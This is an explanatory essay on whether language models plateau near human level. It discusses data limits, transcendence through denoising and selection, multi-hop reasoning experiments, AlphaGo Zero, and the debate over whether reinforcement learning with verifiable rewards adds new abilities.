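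A shortage of text would slow models at whatever level they had reached when it came. That level depends on how much people have written and how efficiently models learn from it. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content. If Chinese has the same share of the usable stock of text, it would supply about 4 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of what Llama 3 used. A model trained only on Chinese text would run short sooner than one trained only on English, although Chinese writers are no less able.

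### Extrapolating past human writers

Dearnaley's argument depends on how advanced the training text is, so an unlimited supply of ordinary text wouldn't solve the problem he raises. In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, he imagines developers trying to make a model behave like someone smarter than anyone who wrote its training text. That text includes a small amount by people with IQs of up to about 160. Dearnaley guesses that a model could extrapolate from this to an IQ of probably 180, maybe 200 and perhaps 220, and he allows 240 for the sake of argument.

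Part of that extrapolation is easy. A cleverer person solves the same problems faster and with fewer mistakes, and reliably solves problems that other people solve only occasionally. It is harder to predict what such a person would do with a problem that nobody else could solve. It is harder still to predict how these new abilities would combine, or what a society of such people would know after generations of teaching each other. Dearnaley thinks the hard parts matter most. He points to geniuses in films, who make the same predictable mistakes because their writers can't imagine how a genius would think.

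He argues that to get past an IQ of 240, developers would need about an internet's worth of new text written at that level. He assumes that a model needs at least 2.4 times as many parameters to imitate someone with an IQ of 240 as to imitate someone with an IQ of 100. By the usual rule, it then also needs 2.4 times as much training text. Each token of that text takes 2.4 times as much computation to generate, so the total is 2.4², or nearly six times what a model at the level of 100 would need to generate the existing internet. In general, a k-fold improvement multiplies the computation by k². If computing power grows only k-fold in each generation, each generation takes k times as long as the last. Some of the new text would also have to report real experiments.

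Exact IQ scores mean little here because they rank people against each other. Someone with a score of 240 isn't 2.4 times as intelligent as the average person in any measurable sense. The volume of text may not be a major obstacle. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were already producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, enough to match the whole usable stock of human text in under seven years.

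Quality is the more serious problem. A model that imitates people will mostly write at their level, so developers need some way to make the new text better than the model's usual output. Villalobos and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that training on model-written text had mixed results. It looked most promising where a program could check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

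Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that a smarter system would learn from less data, much as people do. Dearnaley replies that the training procedure does the learning, and that this procedure doesn't get smarter when the model becomes able to imitate smarter characters.

This argument, unlike the one from a shortage of tokens, implies a flat stretch near human level. The flat stretch would come somewhat above the level of the best individual writers, where extrapolating from them stops working. The argument applies only where people's ability limits what is in the text, so it is weaker for material such as chess games between engines.

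### Limited computation per token

An ordinary transformer does a similar amount of calculation for each token it produces, however hard the token is to get right. In *On the future of language models*, Cotton-Barratt compares one pass through the network to multiplying some large matrices together. A single pass can look up plenty of stored knowledge but can work out very little that is new. Similarly, most adults can recall that 3 × 7 is 21 but have to follow a procedure for long division.

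Dividing a 352-digit number by a 219-digit one, as in his example, takes over 130 steps by hand, and each starts from the remainder left by the previous step. Each step also involves multiplying and subtracting numbers with more than 200 digits. Yudkowsky estimated that GPT-4 could do about 200 steps of any kind in a single pass, which is too few to follow the procedure. The network can't memorise the answers either, because there are more than 10^570 possible questions. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that there might be a shortcut he didn't know about, and said he would have been more confident with an example about finding prime factors.

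This limit has no fixed relation to human level. A model answering in one pass does worse at the division than a patient twelve-year-old with a pencil, though the same model may recall more facts than any specialist.

The limit could still slow progress near human level indirectly. A model can give a brilliant answer in one pass if the answer is already stored in its parameters, and Cotton-Barratt asks what process produced that stored answer. For a base model, it was mostly other people's thinking. If a problem takes more work than fits into one pass, the model depends on someone having already done and published that work. Its progress on such problems would then slow as it approached what people have already worked out.

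That version of the argument fits the fourth premise well, but it applies only to answers given in one pass. A model that writes out intermediate steps can spread the work over thousands of passes.

Cotton-Barratt also suggests that a network may be unable to reproduce some kinds of human thinking. Its architecture might not suit them, it might be too small, or training might never lead to them. A larger model or a better architecture could fix this. Until then, this limitation would probably cause specific weaknesses, which could appear at any level of ability.

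### Knowledge that people never write down

Much of what specialists know is never written down. A joiner can hear when a plane needs sharpening, but a model can't learn to recognise that sound by reading about it. A maintenance engineer may be the only person who knows which valve sticks in cold weather. Manufacturers keep their methods secret. Scientists usually publish the experiment that worked and leave out most of those that didn't. Cotton-Barratt describes a milder version of the same problem, in which people have written about a subject, but rarely or badly.

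Neither more text of the same kind nor a bigger model helps with this. Learning from text would then have a limit below the level of the best specialists, and that limit would differ by occupation. A text-trained model might come close to the best tax lawyers, whose work consists largely of documents, but stay well behind an ordinary joiner. Averaged over many occupations, these separate limits would look more like a gradual slowdown than a single plateau.

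Even mathematicians publish few of their failed attempts, so the papers a model is trained on contain finished proofs but little of the search that led to them. This matters for the plateau argument because the writer's thinking is one of the processes a model is supposed to learn next.

Models can still learn some of this unwritten knowledge. Villalobos and colleagues suggest training on the messages that users send to models. For example, an engineer who corrects a chatbot's advice about a valve writes down something that would otherwise never have been in a training set. Video and sensor readings could supply some of what people can't put into words.

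Other facts are missing from text because nobody knows them. Villalobos and colleagues think models will probably need to learn from the real world at some point, for example through sensors or experiments, to surpass human knowledge of it. This is the fourth premise's clearest connection to human level, meaning what humanity as a whole knows. A model can improve its knowledge of a drug by reading until it has learned what is in print. After that, it can still combine known facts in new ways, but some questions can't be answered until someone runs a trial, which may take years however capable the model is. The slowdown would depend on how long experiments take in each field. Pure mathematics would be largely unaffected, because proofs don't need experiments.

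## How models outperform the people they imitate

A language model imitates many people at once, and a group can often do better than any of its members. Gains from imitation may therefore continue past human level (roughly the best that specialists have written down), where the plateau argument assumes they run out. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines what it means for a model to outperform everyone it learned from, and proves when one way of doing so works.

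In their set-up, k experts produce the training data. An "expert" here is anyone whose answers are in the data, however weak. Each expert f_i gives some probability to every possible answer to a question, and a reward measures how good each answer is. R(f) is the average reward that f earns on a set of test questions. A model f̂ that learns to imitate the experts achieves transcendence if

R(f̂) > max R(f_i), where the maximum is over all k experts.

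A model that imitates exactly can't outperform the best expert if every expert is equally likely to have answered each question. The model with the lowest loss reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities, so its reward is the average of theirs. If three experts' rewards are 60, 70 and 80, the model's is 70. More data or a bigger network would make no difference, because the result is proved for unlimited data and a model that can fit it perfectly.

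### Low temperature as a vote

Changing how a program picks answers from a model's probabilities can let the model outperform the people it imitates. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each answer with the probability the model gives it. Lower temperatures favour the more probable answers. The usual method raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. At 0.1, the first answer's probability rises to 99.9%.

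When the temperature is near zero, the program always picks the most probable answer. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model outperforms the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always picking the most probable answer outperforms that expert. If each expert has one fixed answer to a question, the most probable answer is the one that more experts give than any other, so choosing at a low temperature works like a vote among the experts.

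Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five advisers, it is right 83.7% of the time. But if the advisers all make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many there are. If every adviser gets the same 10% of questions wrong, adding advisers cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%. Voting also lowers accuracy when advisers are wrong more often than right. If three advisers are each right 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

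A model can even improve on a single expert whose errors are random. Suppose someone knows the answer to every question on a test with four options, but picks an option at random 80% of the time. They choose the right option 40% of the time (20% by answering properly and 20% by chance) and each wrong option 20% of the time. A model that learned these probabilities and always picked the most probable option would get every question right.

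A model can also outperform experts who know different things. Suppose a chemist and a lawyer each answer perfectly in their own field and guess among four options in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 62.5%. When their answers are combined, the right option on every question has a probability of 62.5% and each wrong one 12.5%, so the model can again get everything right by choosing the most likely option.

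### Chess players who blunder differently

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, where ratings measure skill well. They started with about a billion human games from Lichess and trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of the games. The three models learned only from players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively, and had no access to a board or the rules. Each model played 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

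At a temperature of 0.001, the models that learned from players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. In 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often make a series of reasonable moves and then lose through one blunder. If they blunder in different ways, the most common move is usually not a blunder.

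This may also explain why the third model failed. Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred at least 100 times, and found less variety in the sets of games with higher rating limits. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that this isn't true of 1,500-rated players compared with 2,000-rated ones. The explanation fits the theorem, but the evidence for it is limited because such common positions occur mainly in openings and endgames. None of the three models got clearly past 1,500, so another possibility is that a network this small can't play much better than that without seeing the board.

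A reader of *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* had already suggested that a model could outperform the people it imitates by leaving out their random errors. The reader's example was Maia, a family of chess bots, each trained on human games at one rating. As far as the reader knew, at least the weaker bots play much better than the people in their training games.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

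*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this removal of independent errors skill denoising and describes two other ways for a model to outperform its sources. In skill selection, the model answers each question as the people who know about that subject would. In skill generalization, it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.

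With two experts, selection requires that the one who is better at a question also tend to be the one who writes about it. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 30% of chemistry questions, and a chemist is the reverse. Each gets 60% on an even mix. If both write equally about both subjects, a model that copies them at a temperature of 1 also gets 60%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. It can outperform them without a vote because the proof about exact imitation assumed that both experts were equally likely to have answered each question, which is no longer true here.

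To test the three modes, Abreu and colleagues built an imaginary world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, linked by 54,500 facts. They took the structure from Wikidata, a public database, but invented all the names so that no model could already know the facts. Each simulated expert knew only part of this world and, in some tests, held false beliefs about the rest. The researchers trained language models on paragraphs these experts wrote about the world, then tested whether the models could complete facts about it.

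| Mode | What each simulated expert knew | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | A random 20% of the facts | Over 80% with 100 experts |
| Selection | 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas | Nearly 100% with enough experts |
| Generalization | One area, and never both of the facts a question required | 34%, against 20% for a simple shortcut |

Denoising worked even though most of the experts were wrong about any given fact, because the right answer only needs to be the most common one. About 20 of the 100 experts gave the right answer, and the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' own 20%.

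In the selection test, accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to what they knew. Real people often write confidently online about subjects outside their expertise, but specialists write most of the textbooks and papers in their own fields. Selection is probably a large part of why GPT-4 could pass professional exams in more subjects than any one person masters.

### Voting on mathematics problems

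Researchers can look for denoising in a real language model by changing how they sample its answers, without further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) did this with the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition mathematics problems. The model solved 49.6% at a temperature of 1 and 69.0% at a low temperature.

Power sampling favours whole answers that are probable under the model, whereas a low temperature favours probable tokens one at a time. Suppose 40% of a model's answers begin with "Let" and all continue in the same way. The other 60% begin with "First" and split evenly among three continuations. At a very low temperature, the model starts with "First", although each of those answers has a probability of only 20%. Power sampling favours the "Let" answer, which has a probability of 40%. When tested, power sampling raised the model's score to 74.8%, close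 to the 78.5% of a version trained with reinforcement learning, but generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

On the hardest GPQA science questions, the same model's score rose from 27.8% to 38.9%. Specialists average about 70%, so this small model remained far below them even with most of its random errors removed.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that a simpler procedure gets most of the benefit. It generates several answers in parallel and repeatedly keeps the partial answers to which the base model assigns the highest probability. This supports the voting explanation, since the improvement comes from answers that were already probable under the base model.

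This stops working on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on another base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. On the 500 competition problems, it scored about 2 percentage points higher than ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, but it didn't solve a wider range of problems. With eight attempts at each problem, power sampling solved 400 at least once, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling. On the AIME, a much harder school competition, power sampling gave no consistent improvement, while reinforcement learning roughly doubled the model's accuracy, from 10% to 19%.

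Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 15% of the time, it will never get the problem right if the temperature is lowered far enough.

These tests don't show transcendence by themselves, because they compare a model with itself, not with the people who wrote its training text. Some of the errors that voting removes are probably the model's own rather than copied from people. The results do show that a base model's ordinary output can greatly understate what it has learned, which matters when judging whether imitation has levelled off.

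### Combining what different people know

Generalization would take a model furthest beyond its sources, but Abreu and colleagues found it the hardest to achieve. One of their experts might know who wrote a film and another might know which award that writer won, but no expert knew both. Given only the film's title, the model had to name the award. The researchers trained it on up to 80,000 examples of this kind of question in which a single expert knew both facts. Its accuracy on new combinations rose steadily with the number of examples, to 34%. More varied phrasing of the single facts raised it to 37%.

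A model might learn to combine facts because this can be simpler than memorising every combined answer. Memorising 80,000 combined answers takes 80,000 entries in a lookup table. Working them out takes 54,500 entries for the single facts, plus a fixed amount of space for the procedure, so it is simpler if the procedure takes less space than 25,500 entries. But the model still got most of the questions wrong, so training doesn't reliably find the simpler solution.

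Accuracy rose above 60% when the model could name the film's writer before naming the award. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization into selection, because each step can now be answered by some expert.

Larger models have similar trouble when they can't write out the steps. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four existing models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts about who was married to whom and where people were born. If the models had learned the two facts from separate documents, they did no better than chance when asked where someone's spouse was born. They succeeded if they could write out the steps or if both facts appeared in one document. They could also often combine an invented fact with one from pre-training. For example, a model trained on the fact that Kevin's favourite programming language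 is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

A model's ability to combine facts about a person may depend on what kind of text about that person it was trained on. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Some of these people also appeared in sentences that combined two facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The models correctly answered up to 76% of new two-step questions about those people but only 1–2% about the others, although they had learned most of the single facts about both groups. The models seem to have learned associations with particular people rather than a general method for combining facts.

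In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a similar failure to the order in which a transformer computes. In their small network, the lower layers correctly identified the friend. The upper layers then had to look up the friend's birthday, which they had never learned to do because the lower layers do that lookup when the question names the friend directly. Running the same layers twice largely solved the problem.

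Models pre-trained on ordinary text have gained only a little of this ability at moderate scale. *Physics of Language Models* tested 8-billion-parameter models pre-trained on 1 trillion tokens.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on prompts that gave three people's birth years and linked other people to them by saying who was born in the same year as whom. Each prompt contained all the facts needed to answer. The best models got about 50% right, against 33% for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when the prompt also included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

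Leading commercial models do much better. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death (radon, since he died at 86). The models had to answer immediately, and always guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
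|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the models more computation before they had to answer. Without those numbers, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of the two-step questions right. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's written reasoning directly and warns of a small chance that some of it went undetected.

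In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts in this way. One of his test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each got it right in all 128 attempts. Developers had also trained these models extensively after pre-training, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from imitation.

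### A higher plateau

Denoising and selection raise the level at which imitation should stop improving a model, but they don't remove the limit. Cotton-Barratt described a base model as averaging over many possible authors. A model that imitates the right authors on each subject, without their individual mistakes, could instead approach the best of what they all know. That level is far above any one person's across many subjects, and could be somewhat above the best specialist's within a single subject if specialists make different mistakes.

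The chess results suggest that models outperform the players they imitate by less as those players get stronger. The models were rated about 500 points above the weakest players, 200 above the next group and no higher than the strongest. The best players in these experiments were far below grandmasters, so the pattern may not hold for specialists in other fields.

Errors that most people share are harder for a model to overcome. In the 1970s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and researchers didn't find until the 1980s that a bacterium causes many of them. A model that learned from medical texts from the 1970s and gave the most common answer would have been wrong about the cause, probably more consistently than the doctors were. Selecting the specialists' answers would not have helped, since the specialists were wrong too.

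Combining facts could take a model past this limit if the pieces of an answer were already in print and nobody had put them together. The number of possible combinations is enormous, and a model that writes out its steps can combine more than two or three facts. But the experiments so far test only short chains of lookups, which a person with the right documents could follow quickly. These experiments show that models can reach conclusions that no single source contained, using relations that people already understand, such as "wrote" and "was born in". Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills outside their taxonomy, and *Transcendence* explicitly makes no claim that low temperatures lead to new abstract reasoning.

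## Training on results instead of human text

The last premise of the plateau argument is that models eventually get past the limits of imitation, or that developers replace imitation with another method. Go is the clearest case of replacing imitation, because DeepMind built some programs that were first trained on human games and one that never used any.

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to predict strong players' moves and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) called arguably the strongest Go player in history, started from random play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its three-step training cycle. A network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these outputs to look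 ahead, running 1,600 simulations per move, and usually finds better moves than the network's first choices. After the game, training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the actual winner. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

For comparison, the team trained a network with the same architecture on human amateur games and tested both kinds of network on professional games.

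| Test on professional games | Trained on human games | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | AlphaGo Zero, 40 days (larger network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

AlphaGo Zero was worse than the human-trained network at predicting professionals' moves, but it was better at predicting who would win and was a much stronger player. It beat the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting to learn, and after 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48.

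Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly throughout training. It didn't stall near the level of the best human players, and there was no reason to expect it to, since nothing in its training was based on how people play.

AlphaGo Zero had several advantages that most tasks lack. It had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could work out the result of any sequence of moves without a real board or opponent. It played 4.9 million games in the first three days, about 19 a second, and every one had an undisputed winner. Self-play also supplied an opponent of the right strength. Even when both sides played at random, one of them won, so the network had something to learn from in its first game.

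### Rewarding correct answers

Language models can learn from results in a similar way when a program can check their answers. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

A training step starts with a problem whose answer is known, or a programming task with tests. The model writes several attempts, often 8 or 16. A checker gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common version called GRPO, the training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers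 it for those in the wrong ones. The updated model then tries the next problems.

Training on results teaches much less per token than pre-training does. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, and every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including any false starts. If all eight attempts fail, each result equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing.

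A major advantage of training on results is that it rewards useful intermediate steps without people having to write them first. Writing out these steps lets the model do more sequential calculation than a single pass allows, because each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. Yudkowsky estimates that GPT-4 performs 200 sequential steps of calculation per pass. At that rate, a 10,000-token answer allows two million, provided the text contains the information that later passes need.

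In *On the future of language models*, Cotton-Barratt expected long answers to help little by default, because something has to break the problem into parts and give each pass the right one. He thought that prompting a model to show its thinking could help, since the text so far would indicate what to think about next. Reinforcement learning goes further by favouring ways of breaking up a problem that lead to correct answers. During training, the model also produces failed attempts and changes of plan, which published papers mostly leave out.

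AlphaGo Zero shows how much extra computation can improve play in Go. Its final network was rated 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo, and 5,185 when it used search. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about 75% of the time.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

In 2025, researchers began to dispute whether this training gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it has more reliably. Much of the dispute rests on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

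pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^256) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average score on a single attempt, pass@1, has risen from 16% to 45%. But its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%, because it no longer solves the second problem.

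In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in several model families, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems.

| Measure | Before training | After 450 steps |
|---|---|---|
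| Training problems, pass@1 | 9.9% | 42.5% |
| Training problems, pass@256 | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| New problems, pass@1 | 10.2% | 28.3% |
| New problems, pass@256 | 69.1% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

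Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the model could guess and read its reasoning on the hardest ones it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests.

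The researchers concluded that the base model sets the limit for current methods. They attributed the contrast with Go partly to the number of choices. A Go player has at most 362 moves to choose from each turn, while a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at each of thousands of steps. Random exploration would almost never produce a correct proof, so training has to start from a model that already writes sensible mathematics. But starting there keeps most attempts close to what the model would have written without the training.

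If this is right, reinforcement learning raises the plateau but doesn't end it. A model could still become far more reliable, since its pass@1 after training was more than 20 points below its pass@256 before training. But which problems it could solve at all would depend on what it had learned by imitation.

### Getting a first success

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a counterexample to the proposed limit. They based it on Manufactoria, an old browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for the solutions, so neither could have been in the model's training text. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at every problem.

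Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because there were no successes to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a solution passed, which helped for about 100 steps but produced almost no complete solutions. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Anyone who stopped watching at step 400 would have concluded that the method had reached its limit.

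Without such help, a model that never succeeds may stay stuck. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a task that the base model never solved. All four failed, even though two of them ran for about five times as long. All four worked on an easier version that the model already solved about 20% of the time.

More attempts per problem also help. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per problem. More steps of the same kind made it worse at mathematics, but it started improving again with 512 attempts per problem. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has about an 8% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a 92% chance in 512.

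Training on small groups of attempts can also make some correct answers less likely. A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one correct answer lowers the probability of other answers, which may include correct ones that weren't sampled. In BroRL's simulations, these losses disappeared when the number of samples was large enough. The flat curve in BroRL was therefore partly a result of the training settings. It resembles a small pseudo-plateau but was unrelated to human-level performance.

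### The evidence from 2026

Later work explains much of the disagreement. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that most standard training goes to problems where pass@256 can't improve. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can't raise its pass@256, and it may reduce the variety of answers the model gives to other problems.

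The researchers tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable, so the model could solve fewer overall. Part of the apparent gain could be chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail it 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers trained only on problems the model had just failed eight times out of eight, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on harder tests. The model could learn from these failures because the training method, unlike GRPO, makes wrong answers less probable even when there is no right one to compare them with.

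Chen and colleagues built a training method on this idea, but the gains were small. The method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. On three larger problem sets, pass@256 rose by 0.4 percentage points or less.

Forgetting may explain why results depend so much on the task. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using a dataset in which some digits were much rarer than others. Reinforcement learning on the rare digits helped at first, but the network later began to forget the common ones. They found the same trade-off between hard and easy problems in language models. A model has little to forget on an unfamiliar task like the factory puzzles, so the gains are visible, but in mathematics, which it already knows well, the losses can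 hide the gains.

Some of the losses are avoidable. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) describes a box-moving puzzle that a base model solved in 4 of 128 attempts. After standard training, the model never solved the puzzle in four of five runs. When the researchers made its attempts more varied on problems it kept failing, it solved the puzzle in all five runs.

Other results still favour the view that little changes inside the model. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that training raised first-attempt accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Probes that detected reasoning mistakes from the model's activations worked about equally well throughout training. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge. The pass@256 of 94.5% before training fits that conclusion, but the rise to 96.9% is a small expansion by the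 measure that started the dispute.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the effect of training on results depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. This conclusion seems to fit the experiments best. Training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it already solves. It can also teach the model to solve slightly harder ones, but it does nothing for problems where the model never succeeds and earns no partial credit.

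### When reliability becomes a new ability

The distinction between reliability and ability matters less on long tasks than the dispute suggests. In janus's example of a 100-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of finishing even once in 256 attempts (its pass@256), while a model that is 99% reliable finishes 37% of the time on a single attempt. Training that raised a model's reliability per step from 90% to 99% would teach it no new kind of step, but would let it do a task it almost never finished before.

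*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) found something similar in software work. The base model failed 83 runs on 113 programming tasks, but most were near misses, and the median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the feature it was supposed to add. After reinforcement learning, the model completed some of the tasks it had failed, and its median number of steps fell from 150 to 98.

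This mechanism could take a model past the best specialists even if Yue and colleagues are right about short problems. A person who tires or loses track may be unable to finish a proof that needs 500 familiar steps in an unfamiliar order. These experiments used fairly small models, mostly with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the record of what leading models can do is better evidence of how far such gains go.

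### Reflection, scaffolding and better training text

In 2023, before the first reasoning models, Cotton-Barratt described other routes past human level, including reflection. People often give better answers after thinking for a while, and models can easily be given more time to think. If a model's quick answers are about as good as a person's, its considered answers could be better. He thought reflection might take models only as far as groups of people could get by working slowly and carefully. The important question for him was whether answers keep improving as thinking time grows without limit. He thought this was probably true of humanity as a whole but probably not of the models of 2023.

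Another route was scaffolding, which is software that feeds a model prompts, processes its outputs and connects it to tools. A scaffold can split a plan into stages, give each stage to a separate copy of the model, and run the code they write. Cotton-Barratt argued that scaffolding can do more than bring out a model's existing potential, because a scaffold could in principle reproduce any traditional, hand-written AI program. A model that plays chess badly can win every game if its scaffold includes the chess engine Stockfish. This shows that a system can be better than the model inside it, though someone else had already built the superhuman part.

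Developers could also have a model reflect at length, train a new model on its improved answers, and repeat. AlphaGo Zero's training cycle has the same structure, with search in place of reflection. Some evidence supports the training half of the cycle. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the written reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its own base model however many attempts the two were given, which reinforcement learning had not achieved.

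In mid-2023, Cotton-Barratt guessed that each round of retraining would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. He assumed a training set of one petabyte, which would have cost about $10 billion to generate at OpenAI's prices. Rewriting only part of it would cost less, and reflecting carefully on every passage would cost more. He guessed that a round might be worth years or decades of human progress in how to think, but said he could be far off. These figures are now dated. For example, the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024 would fill only around 60 terabytes as plain text, about 6% of a petabyte, and would have cost about $1.5 billion to generate at the 2023 price.

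The cycle works only if reflection improves the answers. In Go, training on who won each game corrects the network when its search has misjudged a position. But if a model reflects on economic policy and reaches a false conclusion, retraining on that conclusion will reinforce the mistake.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI should learn mainly from its own interactions with the world. In their proposal, as summarised in Wen's *The Missing Reward* (2025), agents would learn from a continuous stream of experience instead of separate short tasks. Their rewards would come from measurable events in the world, not from people's opinions of their answers, and users would guide which measurements count. The agents would produce more data as they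 acted, so it wouldn't run out as human text might.

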